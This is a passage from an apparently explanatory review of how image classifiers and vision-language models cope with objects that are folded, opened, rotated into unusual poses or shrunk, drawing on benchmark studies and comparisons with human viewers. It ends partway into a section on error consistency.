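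The figures also don't show how much the change of state mattered. To measure that, Sarkar and Kak would have needed a second test set of new photographs showing each object in a state it had in the training photographs. Accuracy of 90% on that set would mean that new states caused almost none of the errors, while 99% would mean that they caused most of them.

Even that comparison would include other changes. The background and pose differ between the training and test photographs, and some of the dataset's listed "state changes" are changes of view, such as turning bowls upside down and photographing remote controls in different orientations.

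Another explanation for the low scores on individual objects is that Sarkar and Kak deliberately chose objects that look alike. They show two red T-shirts and a red towel that are indistinguishable when crumpled, and a chopped tomato that resembles a chopped apple. These pictures illustrate the problem, but the paper doesn't report how often networks confuse towels with T-shirts. If people can't tell the crumpled towel from the T-shirts either, a network's mistake only shows that the photograph contains too little information to identify the object.

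Sarkar and Kak trained the PiRO network on ObjectPI, a dataset that shows objects from fixed viewpoints without changing their state, then tested it on ObjectsWithStateChange, where the state varies. The network named the category correctly for 65.3% of single photographs, compared with 88.1% after training on ObjectsWithStateChange itself. The unfamiliar states may have contributed to this gap, but 16 of the 21 categories, all the individual objects and many of the viewing angles were also new to the network.

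### Training on pairs that look alike

Sarkar and Kak's own method is a way of choosing which objects a network should compare during training. The network turns each photograph into two lists of numbers, or *embeddings*, one for its category and one for the individual object. Training moves the embeddings of the same object closer together and those of different objects further apart. In simplified form, the loss for individual objects is

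$$L = \max(0,\; d_{\text{same}} - 0.25) + \max(0,\; 1 - d_{\text{different}})$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance between embeddings of one object and $d_{\text{different}}$ is the distance between embeddings of two objects. Suppose a red T-shirt and a red towel are 0.3 apart. The second term is then 0.7, so training pushes them apart. If a T-shirt and a bottle are already 1.5 apart, that term is zero and comparing them teaches the network nothing about how to separate them.

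PiRO picks pairs at random from the same category, so many of its pairs are already far apart. The new method also picks pairs of similar objects, some from the same category and some from any category. For the pairs from any category, it divides the embeddings into groups and draws both objects from one group. The number of groups is twice the number of training rounds so far, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 100. With 331 objects, the average group shrinks from about 41 objects to about 3 by round 50. This makes the comparisons harder as training goes on, which is why Sarkar and Kak call the method a curriculum.

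They compared the two ways of choosing pairs using the same network design.

| Task | Random pairs | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Individual object, one photograph | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| Individual object, several photographs | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| Category, one photograph | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Category, several photographs | 91.2% | 89.4% |

The paper's main gain, 7.9 percentage points, is in identifying individual objects from one photograph. Accuracy in naming the category, which is an ImageNet classifier's task, fell slightly. The paper suggests that look-alikes are already close together in the category embedding, so training on them does little to help the network learn what members of a category have in common. The full method does better on categories than PiRO only because it also has an extra layer for combining visual features.

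The curriculum probably helps networks to separate similar objects in general, whether or not folding made them similar. On ObjectPI, where only the pose changes, it raised accuracy at recognising individual objects from 92.7% to 96.2%. That removed nearly half of the errors, compared with a quarter on ObjectsWithStateChange.

### Swapping the states between training and testing

Another experiment, in *Detecting Object States vs Detecting Objects*, withheld certain states of an object during training. Gouidis and colleagues collected 13,744 frames from videos of people handling household objects, covering 18 kinds of object and nine states, such as open, folded and empty. They trained an object detector, YOLOv4, to identify either the object or its state, and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both correct labels and well-placed boxes.

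Over the whole dataset, the detector scored 48.8 for naming objects and 38.4 for naming states, even though it had twice as many objects as states to choose from. The researchers then tested combinations of two kinds of object and two states. In one, they trained the detector on unfolded shirts and folded towels, and tested it on folded shirts and unfolded towels. The table gives weighted averages over twelve such combinations.

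| Training and test pictures | Naming the object | Naming the state |
|---|---|---|
| Both objects in both states, in training and testing | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Each object in one state in training, the other in testing | 49.0 | 8.5 |
| The same, with the training and test states exchanged | 48.0 | 6.4 |

Scores for naming the object fell by about 24 points when its state was new, but the unfamiliar state may not explain the whole drop. Every shirt in the training pictures was unfolded and every towel was folded, so a detector could learn to label anything folded a "towel". The detectors in the swapped tests also trained on only two of the four combinations of object and state, which probably meant fewer pictures.

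The results for individual combinations suggest that changes of shape weren't the main cause. In the four combinations where objects were opened or folded, such as a shirt, swapping states lowered the score for naming the object by an average of 22 points. In the seven where objects were only filled or emptied, such as a bowl, the average drop was 27 points. If shape had been the main cause, the first drop should have been larger.

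In the same experiment, the detector relied mostly on features of the object rather than its state. During training on unfolded shirts and folded towels, "shirt" and "unfolded" apply to exactly the same objects, so the detector can use the same features to predict both. When tested on a folded shirt, a detector that relies on what makes a shirt a shirt will get the object right and the state wrong. This detector fit that pattern, scoring 48 to 49 for objects and 6 to 9 for states. Its knowledge of objects therefore carried over to new states fairly well, considering that the training pictures gave it no reason to ignore the state.

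Gouidis and colleagues also tested whether a detector that had learned "open" and "closed" on one kind of object could recognise those states in another. It could do so mainly when the two kinds looked alike, as bottles and jars do, whereas an open book looks little like an open drawer.

### Can models name the state?

*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether vision-language models recognise an object's state as well as the object itself. Its test set, ChangeIt-Frames, has 25,735 pictures from 650 instructional videos, covering 44 kinds of object in 96 states, such as a whole or a cut apple. For each picture, a model chose among ten short descriptions. The object counted as correct if the chosen description named it, and the state counted as correct only if the description was exactly right.

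| Model | Object correct | State correct | State correct with closer alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.8% | 61.4% | 40.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 90.6% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| ALIGN | 91.0% | 62.0% | 40.3% |
| FLAVA | 96.6% | 63.3% | 56.0% |

The gap of about 30 points partly follows from the scoring, because a model can't get the state right without also getting the object right. When CLIP got the object right, it also got the state right about two-thirds of the time (61.4/91.8). Guessing would give nearly half, since there are roughly two states per object, so CLIP can tell these states apart, but not very well. In the last column, the wrong answers included descriptions written to be confusing, such as "chocolate that is not melted" for a picture of melted chocolate, so those scores also depend on understanding the wording.

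Cropping the pictures to the object barely changed the results, so background clutter wasn't the main difficulty. On 1,736 pictures with human-checked labels, CLIP identified the object's state correctly 65.5% of the time, and SigLIP, a newer model, was correct 79.1% of the time.

The object scores of over 90% suggest that these models usually recognise food and other items after someone has cut or melted them. But most of the wrong descriptions named a different object, which made the right object easy to pick, and the paper doesn't compare recognition before and after the change. ChangeIt-Frames also includes only irreversible changes, so it has no closed umbrellas or folded chairs.

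Reversible changes do appear in a stricter test by Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, which measures only whether a model can name the state. They took 404 pairs of frames from videos that people had filmed with wearable cameras. Each pair shows an object in two states, such as a door slightly open and fully open. The model matches each picture to one of two descriptions, matches each description to one of the two pictures, and picks the description of the change from four options. A pair counts as correct only if all five answers are right, which random guessing would achieve in

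$$0.5^4 \times 0.25 \approx 1.56\%$$

of cases. GPT-4o scored 10.89%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.19% and the best openly available model, Qwen2.5-VL, 5.45%. On an easier measure that averages accuracy over the three tasks, with only two options for the change, GPT-4o scored 65.68%, where guessing gives 50%. It did much better when the two pictures differed a lot (15.79% on the strict score) than when they differed slightly (3.18%). These models are now well over a year old, so the scores don't indicate how well the latest ones would do.

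Many of the mistakes came from how the models answered. In the tasks with two pictures or two descriptions, 92.67% of the errors consisted of giving the same answer twice, such as "closed cabinet" for both pictures. Ukai and colleagues therefore used the probabilities behind Qwen2.5-VL's answers to assign each description to the picture that fitted it better. This matched 73.76% of the pairs correctly. The rule guarantees two different answers, which raises the success rate of guessing from a quarter to a half. Even so, the probabilities evidently reflected more of the difference between the pictures than the model's answers did.

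### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of state on ImageNet classifiers, researchers would need to photograph the same object in two states, from the same angle and against the same background. They could photograph several dozen umbrellas, folding chairs, accordions and laptops, then test a classifier on the pictures without training it further. People would also name the objects, so that the researchers could drop pictures nobody recognises. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, so either answer should count as correct for a shut laptop.

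Each object would serve as its own comparison. Let $b$ be the number of objects that the classifier recognises only when open, $c$ the number it recognises only when closed, and $N$ the total. The accuracy lost by closing them, and its approximate standard error, are

$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

With 200 objects, $b = 60$ and $c = 10$, closing them would cost 25 percentage points, give or take about 7.

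It is hard to keep an object the same size in the picture when it is folded. Seen from the side, an open umbrella a metre wide with a canopy 25 cm deep covers about 2,000 cm². Rolled up, at 90 cm long and 6 cm thick, it covers 540 cm², about a quarter as much. Moving the camera closer wouldn't help much, because the rolled umbrella is nearly as long as the open one is wide and would soon extend beyond the frame. The researchers could instead add a third picture, with the open umbrella shrunk until it covers as many pixels as the rolled one. If the classifier recognises the shrunken umbrella but not the rolled one, small size alone can't explain the failure.

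Researchers should photograph each state of an object in both an ordinary and an unusual position. An umbrella, for example, could be photographed open and upright, open and on its side, rolled and upright, and rolled and on its side. Comparing a classifier's results on the four pictures would show whether it fails on a rolled umbrella lying on the floor because the umbrella is rolled, because it is on its side, or only because of the combination.

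A renderer could produce the same pictures more cheaply if the 3D models have working hinges and folds. *3DB* recreated some of its rendered scenes with real objects, and 85% of the time the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

ObjectNet's photographs may already be enough for a rougher answer. The dataset has about 160 per class, and someone could sort the umbrellas into open and closed in an afternoon. If half were open and a classifier recognised about 30% of all the umbrellas, the difference in accuracy between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A large effect would still be detectable, although the open and closed umbrellas would be different specimens in different rooms.

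## Do newer architectures or larger training sets remove the failure?

Larger training sets have removed much of the failure on photographs, but new architectures have made little difference by themselves. On ObjectNet, ResNet-152 scored 29% in 2019, and the best models of 2025 score around 80% or more. Results are less encouraging for objects tipped to very strange angles. In the broadest such test, of 38 networks, even the best lost 14.5 percentage points when the objects were no longer upright.

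### Thirty-eight networks and seventeen objects

Abbas and Deny ran that test in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They started with about thirty 3D models and kept the 17 that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when the object was within 10 degrees of upright. The 17 include a fire engine, a cannon, a rocking chair and a hammerhead shark. They centred every object in the picture and set its size by hand.

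They turned each of the 17 objects through a full circle in steps of 2 degrees, about three axes and in front of three backgrounds, which gives 17 × 180 × 3 × 3 = 27,540 pictures. Two backgrounds were photographs of a suitable place, such as a road for a truck, and the third was plain grey. The 1,683 pictures within 10 degrees of upright served as the comparison, and the rest counted as unusual poses. They avoided rotations that produce ordinary views. For example, turning the garbage truck about its vertical axis only shows its other sides, so they tipped it over instead.

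All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses. Top-1 accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 points, with an average drop of 29.5. The failure was much milder than the one Alcorn and colleagues found (a median accuracy of 3.09%), probably because these objects were large, centred and turned about only one axis at a time.

The test is less precise than the number of pictures suggests, because there is only one 3D model per class and pictures 2 degrees apart are nearly identical. If a network's accuracy varies between objects with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 17 objects has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{17} \approx 6$ points. A drop of 29.5 points is far too large to be chance, but a difference of a few points between two networks could be chance.

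### Architecture, training method, model size and data

The networks differed in many ways at once, but the amount of training data went with the clearest differences in accuracy.

| Training pictures | Networks | Accuracy on unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 15 | Low, in a tight cluster |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes) | 13 | Higher |
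| 300 million (Noisy Student) | 2 | Highest of all for the larger network |
| 3.6 billion (SWAG) | 3 | Among the highest |
| 400 million with captions (CLIP) | 3 | Lower than the amount of data would suggest |

(The other two networks learned from 64 million pictures.)

The 15 networks in the first row provide the best evidence about architecture, because they all learned from the same pictures. They include convolutional networks, vision transformers, a hybrid of the two, and mixers, which combine information from different patches of a picture without convolution or the transformer's attention mechanism. Their accuracy on unusual poses was similar, which is unsurprising because none has a built-in way to handle rotation in depth.

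Architecture matters more for other kinds of change. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP-trained transformers and ResNets of similar size, and found that compression, blur and brightness changes altered the transformers' outputs less. These edits don't move the object's outline, so the result doesn't carry over to unusual views.

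The training method also had little effect. One of the 15 networks, SimCLR, learned its features without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and it followed the general pattern. Most of the other unusual methods were used with far more training data, so the study can't separate their effects from those of the extra pictures.

Model size mattered when there was enough data. The two Noisy Student networks learned the same way, from a huge collection of pictures that another network had labeled. The larger, with 480 million parameters (adjustable weights), had the smallest drop of all 38 networks. The smaller, with 66 million, did no better than many networks trained on 14 million pictures, even though it took larger pictures as input.

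More training data didn't always help. SWAG learned from twelve times as many images as Noisy Student and did no better. Abbas and Deny suggest that data augmentation may be the reason, since Noisy Student's training randomly rotated and sheared the images, while SWAG's only cropped and flipped them. This is plausible, but they didn't retrain either network to check.

### Angles and backgrounds

When objects were rotated in depth, accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees. The best network labelled a cannon at that angle "harp" or "guillotine", and a tank "shield". This is probably because a quarter turn changes an object's outline more than a half turn does. If a truck seen from the side tips 90 degrees towards the camera, only its roof is visible. After 180 degrees it is upside down but still has the outline of a truck.

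Some of the remaining errors were reasonable. The best network mistook the hammerhead for a tiger shark when the head was hidden, as a person might. It labelled a forklift correctly in all 100 combinations of two rotations, so its failures depended heavily on the object.

Rotating an object within the image plane reveals no new surfaces, yet for most networks these rotations were only slightly easier than rotations in depth. Unfamiliar surfaces therefore can't explain most of the drop in accuracy.

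Abbas and Deny also studied how the background affected accuracy. When they rotated the whole picture instead of only the object, most of the weaker networks did worse, but the strongest did better. Rotating only the background behind an upright object lowered the accuracy of the weaker networks but not of the strongest. Replacing the background photographs with plain grey lowered most networks' accuracy on unusual poses but raised that of the strongest.

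The weaker networks therefore seem to use the background as a clue, so an upright road helps them recognise an overturned truck. The strongest networks seem to do worse when the object and its background don't match. Noisy Student's result might also come from the rotated pictures in its training, but SWAG showed the same pattern without being trained on rotated pictures.

### Objects that are both rotated and small

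Rotating the objects about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than rotating them about one axis at a time. Abbas and Deny then also shrank the objects to about the smallest size at which the two researchers could still recognise them. Shrinking an upright object barely affected the best networks but severely affected most of the others. Rotating and shrinking the objects together lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with ordinary views, and the best network scored 75%.

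A simple formula predicted most networks' scores on the combination well:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated and small}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{small})$$

Suppose a network labels 70% of rotated objects correctly at normal size, and 60% of upright objects at small sizes. The formula predicts $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$ for objects that are both rotated and small, which is what we should expect if the two kinds of failure are independent. Accuracy would be 60% if the network also got every picture wrong when shrunk that it got wrong when rotated, and 30% if it got no picture wrong in both cases.

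This makes it harder to say how many points an unusual pose takes off accuracy. In the example, rotation lowers accuracy from 100% to 70% on a large object, a fall of 30 points, but only from 60% to 42% on a small one, a fall of 18. ObjectNet's photographs combine odd poses with clutter, small objects and unfamiliar designs. The earlier rough estimate was that pose lowers ResNet-152's accuracy there by about 15 points, which would mean a fall from 44% to 29%, or about a third. On clean pictures that the network would otherwise get 75% right, a fall of a third would be about 25 points.

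Under the same formula, many mild changes would together reduce accuracy severely. If a network were 90% accurate under each of ten changes alone, it would be about 35% accurate under all ten together ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Abbas and Deny tested only rotation and scaling, so this extrapolation is too uncertain to rely on.

The formula also doesn't account for differences between objects. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of rotated forklifts and 90% of small ones, but only 50% of rotated chairs and 30% of small ones. The averages are again 70% for rotation and 60% for small size. If the formula holds for each object separately, the network gets 81% of small, rotated forklifts right and 15% of small, rotated chairs. That averages 48%, rather than the 42% obtained by applying the formula to the averages. A good fit to averages therefore doesn't prove that the failures are independent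 for each object.

### Real objects filmed from all sides

To test real objects, Abbas and Deny used Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that people filmed while walking in a full circle around an object. They took 1,000 frames for each of ten ImageNet classes, including toasters, bicycles and bananas, and removed videos of objects that didn't match the ImageNet class, such as sofas labeled "bench".

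The networks were on average 5.2 points less accurate on these frames than on ImageNet-V2's pictures of the same classes. They were already 10.4 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, so comparing the frames with ImageNet-V2 excludes the drop that occurs even on new pictures of ordinary views. Four networks trained on very large datasets, including two CLIP models, were about equally accurate on the frames and on ImageNet-V2.

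The 5.2 points are consistent with the 29.5 on rendered objects because the two tests cover different rotations. Someone who walks around a toaster sees its front, sides and back while it stays upright, which is close to the one kind of rotation that the rendered test left out for the truck. The videos rarely show the underside of anything. Together, the results suggest that classifiers have little trouble with an upright object seen from another side, and that the large losses come from tipping it over. However, the classes also differ between the tests, and a banana has no obvious upright position.

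### Separating robustness from general accuracy

A better classifier usually does better on every test, so a high score on unusual pictures doesn't necessarily mean that it copes with them unusually well. Taori and colleagues introduced a measure called effective robustness to separate the two. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of a network $f$ on ordinary ImageNet pictures and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on a shifted test set, such as ObjectNet. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that is typical for a standard network with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness is then

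$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

To find $\beta$, they fitted a straight line to the accuracies of 78 networks trained only on ImageNet, without any special method for robustness. They first converted each accuracy $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. The line fitted very well, with $r^2 = 0.95$ on ObjectNet and 1.00 on ImageNet-V2.

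For example, suppose network A scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted pictures but loses 14 points, while A loses 5. A hypothetical baseline that subtracts 0.7 on the converted scale predicts 66.5% on shifted pictures for a network with A's ordinary accuracy and 81.7% for one with B's.

| Network | Ordinary | Shifted | Predicted | Effective robustness |
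|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.5% | +8.5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.7% | −5.7 points |

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 2020, and hardly any did much better on ImageNet-V2 than their accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted. Among the accurate models, the largest gain over the prediction, called effective robustness, was 2.1 percentage points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. Models trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points, and the larger Noisy Student network gained 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below its prediction, so a huge training set didn't guarantee a benefit. The team also trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, which lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.

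Noisy Student ranked first on rotated objects despite its modest +1.1. Abbas and Deny likewise found that doing well on ImageNet-V2 or CO3D doesn't always mean doing well on their rendered poses. A network's effective robustness is specific to one test set, so a good value on ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence about unusual views.

### CLIP and the encoders that followed

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes. It has one network for pictures and another for text. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a forklift" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the test classes.

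The three CLIP models that Abbas and Deny tested scored only about 60% on ImageNet, but two of them scored nearly as well on two other collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2 and CO3D, where networks trained on ImageNet typically lost 10 points or more. CLIP's accuracy still fell on rendered objects in unusual poses. Phrases that mentioned the pose, such as "an upside-down forklift", helped slightly with these objects, but did worse than a larger set of general phrases on upright ones.

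Newer encoders (networks that turn pictures into embeddings) have high accuracy and much smaller gaps. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several of them by training a single linear layer on ImageNet's labels while leaving the encoder unchanged. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot scores. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 learned from billions of captioned pictures, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone. The table compares their top-1 accuracy with that of ResNet-152.

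| Model | Method | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Trained on ImageNet | 78.3% | 29% | 6.1% |
| DINOv2 | Linear layer | 87.3% | 66.4% | 81.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear layer | 89.1% | 78.6% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | Linear layer | 88.4% | 79.0% | 86.9% |
| Perception Encoder | Linear layer | 89.3% | 80.2% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

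The accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was 40 to 45 points for networks from 2012 to 2018, and is about 10 points for the three best encoders with a linear layer. The encoder scores date from 2025, so newer encoders may well do better.

The zero-shot rows compare ImageNet scores on 1,000 classes with ObjectNet scores on only the 113 classes the two datasets share, so the higher ObjectNet scores do not by themselves show that the gap has reversed. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder scores 79.0% and SigLIP 2 scores 78.1%.

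With a linear layer trained on ImageNet's labels, Perception Encoder scores 8 points lower on ObjectNet than in the zero-shot test, but 4 points higher on ImageNet. The layer may have learned ImageNet's labelling conventions, such as using "plate" for a served meal. The linear-layer test may also have included more possible labels than the zero-shot test. Whatever the reason, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels evidently misses some objects the encoder can recognise.

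The ObjectNet scores are a better guide than the ImageNet-A scores. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and a steep rise in scores on it is normal for networks better than ResNet-50. Among those networks, Taori and colleagues found at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet.

Several comparisons help to show what raised the scores.

- **Captions.** DINOv3 matches the captioned encoders on ObjectNet without having used any text. It also beats DINOv2 by 12.6 points there but by only 1.1 on ImageNet, so modern encoders with similar ordinary accuracy can still differ greatly in robustness.
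- **Model size.** The three sizes of Perception Encoder score 71.9%, 84.7% and 88.2% on ObjectNet. The larger versions also take larger pictures. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its smallest models improved the most over earlier ones, because they had learned partly from a larger model.
- **Picture size.** Another encoder, EVA, rose only from 82.2% to 83.6% when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, so sharper pictures probably explain little of the progress since 2019.
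- **Training recipe.** With the training pictures and computation fixed, Bolya and colleagues gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by cropping, flipping and recolouring the pictures more heavily.

None of these scores shows how well the encoders recognise closed, folded or crumpled objects.

### Are these tests still out of distribution?

An umbrella viewed from below is out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet, but perhaps not for one trained on billions of pictures from the web. If one picture in 100,000 showed an object tipped over, ImageNet's training set would contain about 13 such pictures, and the 5.4 billion used to train Perception Encoder would contain 54,000. The new encoders may do well because their training data includes these views, rather than because they can recognise an object from an angle missing from that data.

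Taori and colleagues raised the same problem for drawings and sculptures. Models trained on Instagram pictures did well on them, but nobody outside the company knew how many drawings the training set contained. Nobody seems to have counted the unusual views in a web-scale training set either.

Someone who wants a phone to recognise a toppled kettle doesn't care whether the model saw toppled kettles in training. But a model that needs examples of each view will still fail on views that are rare even on the web, and on new products that people have only photographed from the front.

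The evidence suggests that training on more pictures is an important part of the explanation but not all of it. SWAG's 3.6 billion pictures probably included more odd poses than Noisy Student's 300 million, yet SWAG did no better on the rendered objects. DINOv3's large gain on ObjectNet may also come partly from its training method. CLIP's weakness on rendered poses suggests that its 400 million pictures covered ordinary variation much better than tipped-over objects, though the artificial look of the renderings may have contributed.

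Some test pictures may even be in the training sets. ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so a large web crawl could have collected them. People took new photographs at home for ObjectNet, so accidental copies are less likely, at least in training data collected before its release in 2019. A direct test would be to remove unusual views of certain classes from a web-scale training set, retrain the encoder, and compare its accuracy on those views with the original's. Retraining a large encoder would be expensive, but researchers could use a smaller one.

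### Unstable views in nine models

Average scores can also hide particular angles at which a model becomes unreliable. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for these angles in nine foundation models, which are trained once and then reused for many tasks. Some, such as CLIP, were trained on web-scale data, and others only on ImageNet.

They measured how much a model's embedding changes when the camera moves slightly. For a view $v$ with a set of neighbouring views $N(v)$, the instability is

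$$\text{ins}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} d\big(f(v), f(u)\big)$$

where $f(v)$ is the embedding and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They called a view unstable if its score was in the top 3% for that model. One dataset had 8,200 household objects rendered from 72 directions each, and the other was CO3D.

A clustering program then split each model's unstable views into two groups. One consisted mostly of accidental viewpoints, where the camera lines up with the object so exactly that its shape disappears, as when a painting seen from the edge looks like a line. The other consisted of views the researchers judged to be rare by looking at examples, without checking how often such views occurred in the training data. In CO3D, the groups also included blurred and partly hidden objects.

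To measure accuracy, they trained a linear layer on some of the objects in each dataset and tested it on others. These are the results for CO3D.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 878 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 847 | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
| MAE | 631 | 94.0% | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| DreamSim | 266 | 98.8% | 93.1% | 77.0% |
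| CLIP | about 100 | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| DINOv2 | 89 | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Vision transformer trained by sharpness-aware minimisation | 88 | 93.9% | 73.8% | 64.1% |
| DeiT III | 87 | 96.1% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| DINO | 86 | 96.7% | 83.4% | 70.2% |

The four largest models lost less than 6 points on rare views. Four of the five smallest lost 13 to 22, and the fifth, CLIP, lost less than 4. MAE, trained only on ImageNet, also lost less than 4 points, while DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, lost 15. In this test, robustness therefore correlated more closely with model size than with the amount of training data. But each model has its own set of rare views, so the losses were measured on different images.

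On the rendered objects, every model lost between 4 and 19 points of accuracy on rare views. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 40% on stable views to 22% on rare ones and 0.8% on accidental ones. The loss on rare views is more informative than the loss on accidental ones, because even a person could hardly name some objects from an accidental view, such as a painting seen from its edge. But some loss on rare views is likely simply because the method selects views at which the model's output changes quickly.

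Michalkiewicz and colleagues also measured how much the unstable views overlapped across the nine models. For each pair of models, they divided the number of views that fell in a category for both by the number that did for at least one. The average was 0.52 for accidental views but only 0.12 for rare ones. (It was 0.99 for stable views, but two random selections of 97% of the views would already score 0.94.) Some of the disagreement on rare views may come from the clustering, which matched a person's judgement of accidental views only 78% of the time. Even so, an overlap of 0.12 means that views that destabilise one model often don't destabilise another, so a test set built from one model's difficult angles would miss many of another's.

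## How do people and multimodal models compare on the same images?

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and image classifiers on the same renderings, adding the human baseline that Alcorn and colleagues' random poses lacked. People who could take their time chose the right name for 98.9% of the rotated objects, while five classifiers from a few years ago averaged 67.1%. People lost almost all of this lead when they saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds. One vision-language model was already about as accurate as unhurried people in 2024.

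### How the test worked

The researchers downloaded a 3D model for each of 51 ImageNet classes, such as a canoe, a violin and a stretcher. They chose objects that have a clear upright position and look different from different angles, which ruled out pens and balls. They also used only objects that the larger Noisy Student network labeled correctly when upright. That network had lost the least accuracy in Abbas and Deny's comparison of 38 networks.

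They then rendered every object in 180 random rotations without a background. For each object, they picked one rotated picture that Noisy Student labelled correctly and, if there was one, another that it labelled incorrectly. Noisy Student recognised six objects in all 180 poses, so those six have no incorrectly labelled picture. The final set has 147 pictures: 51 upright, 51 rotated and labelled correctly, and 45 rotated and labelled incorrectly.

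Every picture came with two labels, the correct one and a wrong one that Noisy Student had rated as likely. For example, Noisy Student had misclassified one rotated canoe as a toaster, so the options for that picture were "canoe" and "toaster".

The 24 observers were students in Finland, aged 19 to 54. Half of them saw each picture for 40 ms and half for 150 ms. A mask, which was a flickering pattern of coloured squares, then replaced the picture for half a second to interrupt further processing before the two labels appeared. Each person judged 49 pictures and saw no object in more than one pose. They later judged the same pictures again with no time limit, taking 2.0 seconds on average.

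The five classifiers were SWAG, BEiT, ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT, all large networks that had done well in Abbas and Deny's comparison. For each picture, the researchers counted whichever of the two labels the network scored higher as its answer.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
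| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Guessing gives 50% on this test, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. If a viewer recognises a share $k$ of the objects and guesses the rest, the expected accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

By this formula, people recognised about 98% of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 77% at 150 ms and 40% at 40 ms. The classifiers' score corresponds to 34%. (That last figure is only a rough equivalent, because a network doesn't guess at random and a tempting wrong label can pull it below 50%.)

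The five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% when the researchers turned the same objects only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the renderings doesn't explain the networks' errors.

### How far the design favours people

The choice of pictures exaggerates the classifiers' weakness. Noisy Student had failed on 45 of the 96 rotated pictures, and the five other networks averaged 54.2% on those, compared with 80.0% on the pictures it had recognised. In a random sample of poses, the difficult pictures would be rarer. Ollikka and colleagues put Noisy Student's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, and mixing the two scores in that proportion gives

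$$0.855 \times 80.0\% + 0.145 \times 54.2\% \approx 76\%$$

With unlimited time, people got nearly all the pictures that Noisy Student had recognised right, while SWAG, the best of the five networks, got 82% of them right.

Having only two labels to choose from also helps people, because someone who couldn't name the rotated canoe might still see that it isn't a toaster. The 98.9% therefore doesn't show that people could name these objects without being given options, and it isn't comparable with top-1 accuracy over 1,000 classes. The plain background removes both clutter and helpful clues, which suits the test because only the rotation differs between the upright and rotated pictures.

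When there was no time limit, people could also see the labels while they looked, no mask followed the picture, and they had already seen the same picture briefly. Any of these differences could have contributed to the rise from 88.4% to 98.9%, although Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have made little difference because the task was so easy. The comparison between 40 ms and 150 ms is cleaner because only the viewing time and the group of people differed.

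### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

People who saw rotated objects for 40 ms were about as accurate as the classifiers, which might mean that a brief glance works much like a single pass through a network. If so, people and classifiers should find the same pictures hard. Ollikka and colleagues tested this with a measure called error consistency.

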